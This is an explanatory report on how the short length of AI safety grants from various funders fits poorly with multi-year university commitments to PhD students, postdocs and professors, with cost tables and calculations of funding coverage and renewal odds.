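# Short grants and multi-year academic hiring in AI safety

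## What does a university take on when it hires a PhD student, a postdoc or a professor?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Companies, nonprofits and universities all do this research. In universities, the basic unit is a group of students and junior researchers under one professor. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund much of a group's work, and their open calls mostly fund projects of six months to three years. But a PhD student needs three to six years, and a new professor may stay until retirement. A postdoc, a researcher who already has a PhD and works on a fixed-term contract, typically stays one to three years.

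The principal investigator, or PI, is the researcher who holds a grant and is responsible for it, usually a professor. The money goes to the university, which employs the staff and pays the bills. Because a funder commits to the university only for the length of an award, the PI has to keep finding money to cover the university's commitment to a student, which lasts for the length of a degree.

### How long a PhD lasts

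The 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates at American universities in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in their doctoral programs, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, a table from a federal survey of new PhDs. The median was 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, which for many included an earlier master's degree. The center's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* shows that the median from program start across all fields was also 5.7 years, in both 2014 and 2024.

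British PhDs are shorter. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main government research funder, pays for full-time "studentships" that usually last between three and four years. For example, the University of Southampton's *AHRC Doctoral Landscape Award Funding*, for the arts and humanities, covers 3.5 years, and the page for the University of Surrey's *Deep learning sign language production* project lists a three-year studentship alongside four-year ones.

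PhD positions in continental Europe usually last three to four years, and in several countries the student is an employee. Dutch universities usually give PhD students a four-year employment contract, and Danish universities usually give a three-year one. Swedish PhD students have four years of full-time study, but teaching duties often extend this to five.

The American and European figures measure different things. The American figure is the median time graduates took, so half took longer. The European figures are mostly the length of the funding, and a student can take longer than that to finish. European students also tend to arrive with a master's degree, while many American programs admit students straight from a bachelor's and give them coursework for the first two years.

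### Who pays the student, and what the university has promised

An American PhD student's pay can come from four sources, and one student commonly draws on several of them over a degree. A fellowship is money awarded to the student, for instance by a government agency or a foundation. A research assistantship is a part-time job paid from a professor's grant, and a teaching assistantship is one paid from the department's teaching budget. The department may also pay the student from its own funds, often in the first year. Grants pay the wages of most graduate researchers at the University of California, a public system with ten campuses, according to its *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026).

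Many departments add a written guarantee to these sources of funding. Stanford's computer science department tells its PhD students on its *Funding* page that they are "guaranteed funding as long as they make satisfactory academic progress." An offer letter that Stanford (2026) sent to one applicant in February 2026 promises tuition, health insurance and a stipend until graduation, on the same condition. The letter gives the current stipend, $14,087 a quarter for three quarters, but doesn't specify the amount for the coming year.

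The department makes this promise, but the professor pays for most of the degree. First-year students may rotate among research groups, during which the host professor and the department each pay half of the student's appointment, according to Stanford's *PhD* page of frequently asked questions. By the middle of the spring quarter, the student must settle with a permanent adviser, who pays in full from then on. If the student holds a fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much American computer science research, the adviser still tops it up to the departmental rate until the student finishes.

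*Financial Assistance for PhD Students*, the policy of Stanford's electrical engineering department, requires students to find a dissertation adviser as part of making "satisfactory progress." A student whom no professor will take on can therefore lose the guarantee without failing an exam.

Elsewhere, the funding commitment often has a time limit. Stanford's provost, Jenny Martinez (2024), confirmed to the graduate workers' union that the university commits to funding PhD students for twelve months a year for up to their first five years. That is less than the computer science department offers and less time than the median American computer science PhD takes. Dartmouth's *PhD in Computer Science* also comes with up to five years of funding. Under the University of Toronto's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD)* rules, the funding period for computer science students depends on their previous degree: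 60 months after a bachelor's, 48 after a master's from another department or university, and, from fall 2026, 44 after a master's from the same department.

Some departments promise less. UT Austin's *Cost and Aid* page says that most computer science PhD students receive support for their first five years, but does not guarantee it. Florida State University's *Graduate Student Financial Support Policy and Statistics*, an older policy, says that the computer science department aims to support students until they graduate, "provided that sufficient funds are available." DePaul University's *PhD Funding* page, for a doctorate in its computing college, describes a four-year stipend that a committee reviews every year, and warns that the university has no institutional funding for students entering in fall 2026.

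A firm funding guarantee moves the risk of losing grant money from the student to the department, while a weak one leaves it with the student. Under a firm guarantee, if a grant ends in a student's fourth year, the university has to find a teaching post or spare money, an arrangement known as a backstop.

### The admissions calendar

Departments take new PhD students once a year. Most American programs close applications around December, send offers in February and March, and enroll students in August or September. In the Stanford letter, dated February 6, the department invited the applicant to a visit weekend in mid-March and required an answer by April 15, after which both the place and the money would lapse. The degree begins in the autumn. Stanford's bioengineering department tells applicants in *Timelines and Decisions* to expect PhD decisions by early March and to enroll that September.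 British studentships commonly start in October, though universities there have more freedom to recruit at other times.

A PI has to decide in winter how many new students the group can support, often before knowing which grants will come through. NSF proposals usually take six to eight months to review, according to *Funding*, a chapter of advice for computer science professors. Money that arrives in May is too late for that year's admissions round, so a student recruited with it applies in December and starts about sixteen months after the grant did. The PI can avoid this delay by putting somebody already in the department on the project.

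### What a student costs in a year

Besides the stipend, the grant pays some or all of the student's tuition, sometimes benefits such as health insurance, and overhead. Overhead goes toward the university's general costs (buildings, libraries, computing and administration). Universities call it "indirect costs" and charge it as a percentage of certain direct costs, which normally exclude tuition.

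According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cost sheet for 2024–25, a PI pays about $88,000 a year for a research assistant on an off-campus project, where the university charges a fee of only 10 percent. On campus, the full overhead rate of 59 percent may apply, which would bring the total to roughly $111,000 if it applies only to the stipend. The table lists these totals alongside the worked example in *Funding*, which uses 2022 figures from the University of Texas at Austin.

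| Yearly charge to the grant | Texas, 2022 (*Funding*) | MIT, off campus, 2024–25 | MIT, on campus (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend or salary | $40,000 | $52,100 | $52,100 |
| Benefits | $12,000 | not listed | not listed |
| Tuition | $11,300 | $27,900 | $27,900 |
| Travel | $4,000 | none | none |
| Overhead or fee | $32,700 | $8,000 | $30,700 |
| Total | $100,000 | $88,000 | $110,700 |

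A university with an overhead rate of 59 percent keeps less than 59 percent of a grant, because overhead is added on top of the other spending and the rate applies to only part of that spending. In the Texas budget, the rate was 58.5 percent and overhead came to about a third of the total. MIT (2026) reports that overhead takes 29 cents of each federal research dollar across its campus. Some foundations refuse to pay overhead on gifts. In that case, money that would have supported a Texas student for one year lasts about a year and a half, by the arithmetic in *Funding*.

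Over 5.7 years, the two MIT totals come to about $500,000 and $630,000 at constant prices. *Funding* gives a similar figure of $500,000 for a dissertation that takes five student-years, which is about what an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career professors, covers.

The university also spends money that doesn't appear in the PI's budget. MIT pays 55 percent of a research assistant's tuition, or about $34,000 a year at the 2024–25 rate. According to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026), the university is reducing the central budget's contribution to this subsidy each year through fiscal 2028, and schools and departments are making up the difference so that PIs on outside grants pay no more than before.

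PhD students cost less elsewhere. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's engineering school tells its researchers to budget at least $50,588, before overhead, for a PhD student in 2026–27 (*Proposal Budget Resources*, 2026). In Britain, a research council studentship starting in October 2026 provides at least £21,805 a year for the student and £5,238 in fees for the university, according to Prospects' careers guide *Research Council funding*. The total, about £27,000, is well short of what the degree costs to provide. British universities recover only about 46 percent of their spending on PhD students and lost £1.8 billion on doctoral training in 2022–23, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD fees only cover 20 per cent of costs*.

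None of these costs stays fixed for the length of a degree. The University of California's minimum rate for graduate researchers rose by about 63 percent in three years. Britain's minimum stipend rose by 36 percent in cash terms between January 2021 and January 2026, according to UKRI's studentship statistics. Because a grant is usually a fixed sum, a PI who budgeted for a student at the start of either period would have run short.

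### Postdocs

A postdoc is a much smaller commitment than a PhD student. The contract commonly runs for one to three years, sometimes one year at a time with renewals, and usually ends when the grant funding it does. The university promises a salary until then and doesn't have to support the postdoc through a degree. In some countries, employment law gives long-serving fixed-term staff further rights. PIs can advertise postdoc positions at any time of year.

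Salary that depends on grants and stops when they stop is called soft money. Most postdocs are paid this way. UKRI's grants support around 16,000 full-time-equivalent postdocs a year, whereas it had 1,955 active fellowships in 2024–25, and only a minority of its fellowships are aimed at people just out of a PhD. In Britain, a postdoc paid from a grant is called a postdoctoral research associate, or PDRA.

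A postdoc tends to cost a grant more per year than a PhD student does. The Alabama minimum for a postdoc is $71,233, which covers a $56,400 salary and $14,833 in benefits. There is no tuition to exempt, so overhead applies to the whole amount. At an illustrative overhead rate of 50 percent, the postdoc would cost about $107,000, while a PhD student at the same school would cost about $66,000 if overhead applied only to the stipend. However, the PI can end a postdoc position after a year or two without leaving anyone halfway through a degree.

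### Professors

A faculty line is a professorship that a university has agreed to pay for. In the United States, the person hired normally starts as an assistant professor on probation. This probation, called the tenure clock, usually lasts about six years. Colleagues and outside experts then judge the candidate's research, teaching and service. Successful candidates receive tenure, an appointment with no end date that the university can terminate only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Candidates who are denied tenure generally get one final year. Britain has no tenure in this sense, but most lectureships become permanent after a shorter probation. Germany's junior professorships last up to six years, and only some lead to a permanent post.

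The median American computer scientist finishes a PhD at 30. A professor hired at 32 who retires at 67 holds the position for 35 years, so universities pay for professorships from income they expect to last, such as tuition, state funding and endowments. But even a tenured professor may depend on grants for part of the year. Most large American research universities expect PIs to pay their own summer salaries from grants, as *Funding* explains, and the NSF allows no more than two months of such pay a year across all its grants.

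Separately from the faculty line, the university gives a new professor a start-up package to set up a group before outside grants arrive. The money is mostly for students, equipment and travel, and usually has to be spent before the tenure decision. Because the university does not charge overhead on its own money, a start-up package pays for more than a grant of the same size. On the Texas figures, $500,000 buys nearly eight student-years as start-up money but only five as a grant. MIT recently removed the 55 percent tuition subsidy from new start-up packages, which must now budget for a student's full tuition.

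A donor who pays for a start-up package helps a professor whom the university has already decided to employ. To pay for the post itself, a donor has to endow a chair, which means giving capital that the university invests and draws on each year, typically at 4 to 5 percent. At 4.5 percent, a gift of $5 million yields $225,000 a year, roughly the salary and benefits of one senior professor, with nothing left for students. Universities will often name a chair after a donor for much less. The gift then covers part of the salary for an existing post, and the number of professors stays the same.

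## How long do AI safety grants last?

A grant's award length is the time from its start date to its end date. The funder may have promised money for only part of that time, called the committed period, such as the first year of a three-year project. Funders usually advertise the award length, and applicants often have to look for the committed period in the fine print.

### Calls for research projects

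Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran a call for technical research in early 2025 and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it said that grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and that a single project, with funding for salaries and research expenses, would typically last six months to two years. It gave no length for the other four kinds of grant: research expenses such as computing, start-up packages for new professors, general support for existing research organizations, and money to found new ones.

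The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the fund, and its backers include other governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an AISI document for applicants, recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general, but only 4 to 6 months for those AISI funds directly. Applicants sent one proposal to the whole coalition of funders, so they may not have known at first which range would apply to them. One applicant asked about a "4-18 month project duration," which matches neither range.

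AISI also has a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists no award length for the fund.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds longer projects. Its 2026 call on the science of trustworthy AI offered grants of one to three years, with up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier. However, it pays for large multi-year projects one year at a time, so it may commit to only one year of funding.

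Schmidt Sciences also manages a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The call is for research on the risks from interactions among many AI agents built and run by different people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists project lengths of one to two years and funding of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious work. Applications closed on August 8, 2026.

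The Cooperative AI Foundation had offered similar lengths on its own. Projects under its *Research Grants 2025* could last up to two years, had no fixed upper limit on cost, and could start as late as a year after the application deadline. The Alignment Project preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing, although AISI would consider later dates.

Coefficient Giving has also funded AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions for managing AI's risks. Its most recent governance call offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, according to *Request for Proposals*, an AI-generated listing on an effective altruism website. A separate call, for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, bordered on AI safety. It offered $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years, according to the forecasting team's launch announcement, also titled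 *Request for Proposals*.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, sets no fixed range of lengths for its *Secure AI Grant*, which funds both short-term and multi-year projects. Grants typically range from $10,000 to more than $300,000. For longer or more expensive work, the institute may pay in installments and make the later ones depend on progress.

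### Grants to individuals

Some funders pay a person instead of a research group. Coefficient Giving's career development and transition program supports graduate study, postdocs, unpaid internships and periods of independent study. These grants are one-off by default, and most cover less than a year. The main exception is support for PhD programs. Staff have sometimes told people funded for independent research that renewal was unlikely.

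The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations to projects on AI and other long-term risks, also makes many grants to individuals. A typical grant pays a stipend for several months or a year of research or retraining.

A short grant causes fewer problems in these cases than in a university group. Someone who needs six months to move from software engineering into safety research can finish the move within the grant and then look for a job. A new PhD student can't finish the degree in that time, but the exception for PhDs shows that a funder whose grants are mostly short can make a longer one when the activity requires it.

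OpenAI combined both approaches in its $10 million of Superalignment grants, which it announced in December 2023 and awarded in 2024. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans.

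### Terms compared

| Funder and program | Year | Size of grant | Award length | Renewal and related terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | 2025 | $50,000–$5 million | 6 months–2 years for single projects | None stated |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | 2025 | £50,000–£1 million | 6–24 months recommended; 4–6 months if AISI funds directly | Extra money possible but not guaranteed |
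| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 | Not stated | None stated |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, research grants | 2025 | £10,000 or more | Up to 2 years | Start within a year of the deadline |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed January 2026 | $200,000–$2 million a year | 1–2 years | Renewal or expansion possible |
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning | Closed February 2026 | $100,000–$1 million | 6 months–2 years | Funder is winding down the parent fund |
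| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million–$5 million or more | 1–3 years | Later yearly payments depend on progress |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million | 1–2 years | Extensions case by case |
| Foresight Institute, Secure AI | Quarterly deadlines | Typically $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short-term and multi-year | Later installments may depend on progress |
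| Coefficient Giving, career transition | Rolling | Varies | Mostly under 1 year, except PhDs | One-off by default |

Most of these funders set a range for the total grant, so the same amount spread over more years supports a smaller group. In the lower tier of the Schmidt call, for example, a PI who receives the full $1 million for three years has a third as much to spend each year as one who receives it for one year. Coefficient Giving set its governance range per year, so a second year could double the grant.

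Renewal terms, where they exist, are vague. Under the governance listing, a grant may be renewed or expanded if the project succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute told Alignment Project applicants that additional funding "may be available" and that a request would need a rationale, a budget and an assessment of the impact. A department could not guarantee a student's pay on the basis of either statement.

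Funders are more flexible about the length of a project before it starts than afterwards. AISI doesn't treat its recommended ranges as strict limits, but once it has signed a funding agreement, the grantee must finish all activities by the agreed dates. If the grantee can't complete the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. In the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences asks applicants to propose work they can finish in the time stated. It considers requests for no-cost extensions, which give grantees longer to spend the same money, but doesn't guarantee them.

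An Alignment Project grant can also end early. The agreement is with the lead researcher's university, and according to AISI's guidance, it will terminate if the researcher moves to another university during the project. This is a particular problem for junior academics, who often have to move to get a permanent post.

Grantees also receive the money after a delay. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the funders pay monthly in arrears after the grantee reports on milestones, and they pay in advance only in exceptional circumstances. The grantee therefore has to pay salaries before being reimbursed, which a large university can do easily but a small nonprofit may struggle to do.

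### Irregular calls

Several of the largest programs have no fixed schedule, and the Alignment Project is the clearest example. This makes a two-year grant more of a problem for a PI, who can't count on applying to the same program again before the grant ends.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the fund in July 2025 with £15 million and labeled the application calendar "Round 1." It told applicants they could revise unsuccessful proposals and resubmit them in future funding cycles. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

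The British government announced the awards in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and said that a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute made the same announcement. In March, its *Our priority research areas* still listed a summer reopening.

By August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had changed its plans. It said in a notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to run other academic grant programs. The notice gave no reason.

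In February, the government said £27 million was available through the fund. According to the August version of the site, the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. If both statements are accurate, the first round used all of the money announced in February, and a second would have needed new contributions. That could explain the change of plan, but AISI hasn't confirmed it.

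The change left the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants without the second attempt they had been told to expect. It also affected successful applicants with short projects. A six-month project starting in March 2026 would have ended around September, just after its PI could have expected to apply for more money.

Coefficient Giving's calls have been irregular too. It launched its 2025 technical safety call partly as an experiment to measure demand, by its own description, and the call's page still showed applications as closed in July 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Its governance call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving wrote in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance that it would probably open more governance calls but hadn't decided when.

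Coefficient Giving's forecasting call had stopped accepting applications by February 7, 2026. On February 25, while applicants were waiting for decisions, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call, according to its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than it had originally announced.

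Coefficient Giving still expected to increase its overall spending on AI governance in 2026, but it was moving staff time from the open call toward finding and filling gaps itself. That approach may work well for researchers whom the staff already know, but others have lost a standard way to apply.

Other funders have been more regular. Schmidt Sciences had a safety call open in early 2025 and another in spring 2026. The Foresight Institute reviews applications every quarter and has about $5 million to award each year. But regular deadlines don't guarantee a steady supply of grants. Foresight warned that it was shifting the program's focus and would fund only a small number of exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

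Several programs have opened or taken applications since August 2026:

- On August 24, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training AI models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits can pay for experiments but not for a student's salary.
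- The Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants under Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* are between $100,000 and $2 million. The deadline was October 23.
- The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call closed on October 31. It offers money, computing and office space, and gives priority to people who will work in person at hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. This makes it a poor fit for most university groups elsewhere.
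- ARIA was accepting applications in October for two programs, Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

A PI looking for money in the autumn of 2026 could therefore apply to these programs, but each has a narrower purpose than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which covered 21 research areas. A PI whose grant is ending may have to change research topics to fit whichever call is open, even if a student is halfway through a dissertation on the current one.

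### Is "one to two years" accurate?

Nearly all AI safety project calls with stated lengths allow projects within a range of six months to three years. The main exception is the projects that AISI funds directly. People often describe AI safety grants as lasting one to two years, which matches the governance and multi-agent calls exactly. However, the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's technical call allow six-month projects, most career transition grants can also be shorter than a year, and Schmidt Sciences allows projects of up to three years.

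The description also applies only to project grants. Five-year fellowships, research centers and start-up packages follow different schedules, and some AI safety academics have been funded through them. Someone who looked only at open project calls would miss this money.

Public information isn't enough to calculate a reliable average grant length, which depends on how many grants each funder made and how long each one was. Six of the calls in the table have both a minimum and a maximum length. The average across those six would be nine months if every grantee had taken the minimum and 26 months if every grantee had taken the maximum. These figures count each call equally and treat the recommended ranges as limits.

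To calculate the average length of AI safety grants, researchers would need the start and end dates of individual awards, which funders often don't publish. Coefficient Giving's public grants database, for example, lists the amount and date of each grant, but only some descriptions give a period. The average would also depend on the weighting. A £50,000 grant for six months and a £1 million grant for two years average 15 months if each grant counts equally, but about 23 months if grants are weighted by amount.

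To measure how long funders support a group, one would have to link each grant to the group's earlier and later grants, including renewals that never went through an open call. A PI who receives three consecutive two-year grants has six years of funding, enough for the median American computer science PhD, but even a complete list of grant dates would show each grant as two years long.

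## How much of a PhD or an academic post can a short grant pay for?

A two-year grant rarely pays for two years of a new student's degree, because the grant usually starts months before the student does. The lead time is the gap between the start of a grant and the day the person it pays for begins work. The share of a degree that a grant can pay for, its covered share, is:

covered share = (award length − lead time) ÷ length of the degree

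If the lead time is longer than the award, the covered share is zero. For a postdoc, the length of the post replaces the length of the degree in the formula. The formula includes only time, so its result holds only if the grant has enough money to pay the person throughout.

### A PhD student on a two-year grant

The Alignment Project's first round, for example, had a published calendar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. Successful applicants would have two weeks to sign a funding agreement, and AISI expected projects to start within two weeks of signing. A prompt grantee would have started around 1 December 2025, so a 24-month project, the longest AISI recommended, would have ended around 30 November 2027.

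The next usual start date for a British PhD was October 2026. For example, the University of Oxford's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, which is partly for research on AI governance, starts then. A student who joined an Alignment Project group that October would have arrived ten months into the grant, with 14 months left. That is 29 percent of a four-year PhD, 23 percent of a five-year one, and 20 percent of the median American computer science PhD, which takes 5.7 years.

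The table gives the same calculation for other award lengths. Three years is longer than the Alignment Project recommended, but Schmidt Sciences allows it.

| Award length | Months left for a student who arrives after 10 months | Share of a 4-year PhD | Share of a 5-year PhD | Share of a 4-year PhD if the grant starts with the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 12 months | 2 | 4% | 3% | 25% |
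| 18 months | 8 | 17% | 13% | 38% |
| 24 months | 14 | 29% | 23% | 50% |
| 36 months | 26 | 54% | 43% | 75% |

The wait takes ten months from every grant, so short grants lose the largest share of their time. A 24-month grant supports the student for 14 months, seven times as long as the two months left from a 12-month grant.

November is also a fairly good month to win a grant. A two-year grant won in May would have only eight months left after the sixteen-month wait before the PhD starts, enough to cover 13 percent of a five-year PhD.

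The simplest remedy is to start the grant when the student starts. Moving the start from December 2025 to October 2026 raises the covered share of a four-year PhD from 29 to 50 percent without raising the total cost to the funder. But the research then starts ten months later, which matters to a funder who thinks the results are urgent.

Another remedy is to fund a student already in the department. If that student has two years left, a two-year grant can pay for the rest of the degree. King's College London (2025) lists a PhD student from the PI's existing group on the core team of a project at the university that Open Philanthropy funds. This approach moves a student into safety research from another topic, or keeps one in it, but doesn't increase the number of PhD students.

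Time is a tighter limit than money in these examples. At the research councils' minimum rates, a British student costs about £27,000 a year in stipend and fees, or £108,000 over four years, about a quarter of the average Alignment Project grant. Oxford Brookes University's *PhD Studentship* (2026), a three-year position on "intrinsically-aligned machine learning" with money from the Leverhulme Trust, pays the same minimum stipend of £21,805 a year. That comes to about £65,000 over three years, not much more than the £50,000 minimum for an Alignment Project grant.

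American students cost far more, but a grant can still end before its money runs out. The lower tier of the 2026 multi-agent call offers up to $300,000 for a project that must finish within two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation says overhead on projects funded by Schmidt Sciences can't exceed 10 percent. With 10 percent overhead, an MIT student costs about $88,000 a year, so $300,000 would pay for one student for 3.4 years.

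### Postdocs and professors

Hiring a postdoc doesn't depend on the admissions round. If recruitment takes four to six months, a two-year grant pays for 18 to 20 months of work. That is 75 to 83 percent of a two-year post, or 50 to 56 percent of a three-year one. A one-year grant pays for six to eight months. The four-to-six-month projects that AISI funds directly would leave a new postdoc at most two months to work, so they only make sense for people who are already employed.

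Recent job advertisements show similar delays. King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026) is for a project that AISI selected and a British research council funds. (Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules and incentives so that self-interested people produce a good outcome.) King's advertised the job on 24 February 2026. The successful applicant must start by 1 September, and the contract ends on 29 February 2028, so someone who started on the last permitted day would be employed for 18 months.

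That end date would fit a two-year project that began in March 2026, about three months later than the Alignment Project's original calendar implied. If the project did begin then, the delay would have helped a PI who wanted to hire a PhD student, because a student arriving in October 2026 would have had 17 months of funding (35 percent of a four-year degree) instead of 14.

The Open Philanthropy project at King's College London had more trouble with timing. It is developing what King's calls latent probes, simple algorithms that check a language model's internal activity for early signs of misbehavior. King's first advertised a postdoc position on 3 October 2025, with a contract until 31 October 2027, almost 25 months away. On 4 March 2026, it advertised a position with the same title, grant and end date (King's College London, 2026). A postdoc starting on 1 April would have had 19 months,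 and one starting on 1 July would have had 16.

King's didn't explain the second advertisement. The first search may have failed, the person hired may have left, or the PI may have wanted a second postdoc. If King's was still trying to fill the original position, the search had used five months of the time available.

The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026), which Open Philanthropy funds, also has a fixed end date, 31 December 2027. Oxford advertised the job in February 2026 and closed applications on 2 March, so the postdoc would have had at most 22 months. Oxford may extend the contract if it finds more money, as King's may for its mechanism design post.

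A university doesn't need time to hire a professor who already works there, so a grant can pay for some of the professor's research time from the first day. But a two-year grant covers only a small part of the university's commitment. Two years is a third of a six-year tenure clock and about 6 percent of a 35-year career.

### What the Alignment Project told applicants about hiring

One applicant to the Alignment Project pointed out to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that starting within two weeks left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay would take time from the project. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their timelines, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal solely because the principal investigator needed to hire.

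This reply helps PIs start a project more than it helps them extend one. A PI who sets aside the first five months of a 24-month project for recruitment has a postdoc for only 19 months. AISI's recommended lengths weren't strict limits, so the PI could have asked for 29 months to get two years of work, but AISI didn't say whether it would agree.

Another applicant asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) whether it made sense to budget for postdocs on such short projects, or whether AISI expected the money to pay mainly for principal investigators' time. AISI said it had no preference and that grants could pay for postdocs and PhD students who worked on the project.

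AISI was less willing to fund whole degrees. When an applicant asked for a PhD scholarship that would continue after the project, AISI replied that the funding was "not intended to cover a full four-year PhD." The student's funded work had to take place during the project and contribute to its objectives, so a PI couldn't use the grant to pay a student after the project ended, even if the budget had room for it.

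Deferring the start was possible but not automatic. AISI told applicants that it would try to accommodate those who needed a March 2026 start, and that new professors who were still hiring could request a delay. It did not mention waiting for an October intake in either answer. A PI who wanted the 50 percent covered share would have had to argue for a delay in the application.

The UK AI Security Institute also required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization for the duration of the grant. This excluded most PhD students from leading a project, since British universities don't usually employ them as staff. It could also exclude a postdoc whose contract would end before the grant did.

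Monthly payment in arrears exposes the university to a further risk. The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund also pays monthly in arrears, and aims to hold a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing.

The grant can also cover a smaller share than planned, without warning, because the agreement ends if the PI changes university. A postdoc may then lose their funding. A PhD student may be able to transfer with the PI, but one who stays will need other funding and perhaps another supervisor. If the PI in the original example left in June 2027, a student who started in October 2026 would have received eight months of funding, or 17 percent of a four-year PhD.

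### The odds of an unbroken series of grants

A PI who can't fund a whole PhD with one grant can try to fund it with several in a row. If the first grant starts when the student does and the others follow without gaps, a five-year PhD takes three two-year grants. The PI therefore has to win two more grants after the first, from the same funder or a different one.

If each of the student's two renewals has an independent 70 percent chance of success, the chance of winning both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The student therefore has about an even chance of losing grant funding before the end of the degree.

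| Length of each grant | Renewals for a 5-year PhD | Chance of unbroken funding at 70% per renewal | Chance at 90% per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 2 years | 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 3 years | 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 70 percent figure is an assumption, because AI safety funders don't generally publish renewal rates. It may be too high for a PI who has to compete in open calls. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5 percent of its applicants. If every application had that chance and the results were independent, a PI would need 16 applications for a 70 percent chance of at least one grant. An established group with good results should do better than the average applicant, but it needs calls to be open at the right time.

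The 49 percent figure also simplifies by treating the two renewals as independent. A group that wins its first renewal is probably stronger than average and more likely to win the second. In the extreme case, 70 percent of groups would win every renewal and the rest would win none, so the chance of unbroken funding would be 70 percent. With a 70 percent renewal rate, the true chance is probably between 49 and 70 percent.

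Measured in months, the average loss is also smaller than the 49 percent figure implies. If a failed renewal ends the grant funding for good, the student has a 30 percent chance of losing it after two years and a 21 percent chance of losing it after four. On average, the grants pay for about 47 of the 60 months, or 78 percent of the degree. But a department that guarantees funding has to plan for the bad cases as well as the average. If a student loses the grant after two years, covering the remaining three would cost about $264,000 at the MIT rate with a 10 percent fee.

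If a grant starts before the student arrives, the PI may need an extra renewal. Two two-year grants, and so one renewal, cover a four-year PhD if the first grant starts when the student does. If the student arrives ten months into the first grant, the two grants provide only 38 months of funding and the PI needs a third. If each renewal has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance of funding the whole degree falls from 70 to 49 percent. Deferring the first grant until the student arrives avoids this drop.

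These calculations assume that each student depends on one series of grants. A PI with several grants can move students between them, and a department can offer teaching work or its own money, so a failed renewal doesn't necessarily end a PhD.

### When the funder has promised only one year

The calculations so far use the length of the award, but a university can rely only on the period for which the funder has committed money. For large multi-year projects at Schmidt Sciences, that period may be a single year.

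Schmidt Sciences funds teams in the 2026 multi-agent call through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and money for later years is "not assured," according to the FAQ the Cooperative AI Foundation published for the call. Each year, the team submits a scientific and financial report, and Schmidt Sciences decides on the next payment partly by comparing the team's progress with the goals in its proposal.

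A two-year project could cover 50 percent of a four-year PhD if the student enrolled when the project began. If only the first year's funding had been committed by then, the committed money would cover 25 percent. If the student enrolled ten months into that first year, it would cover two months, or 4 percent.

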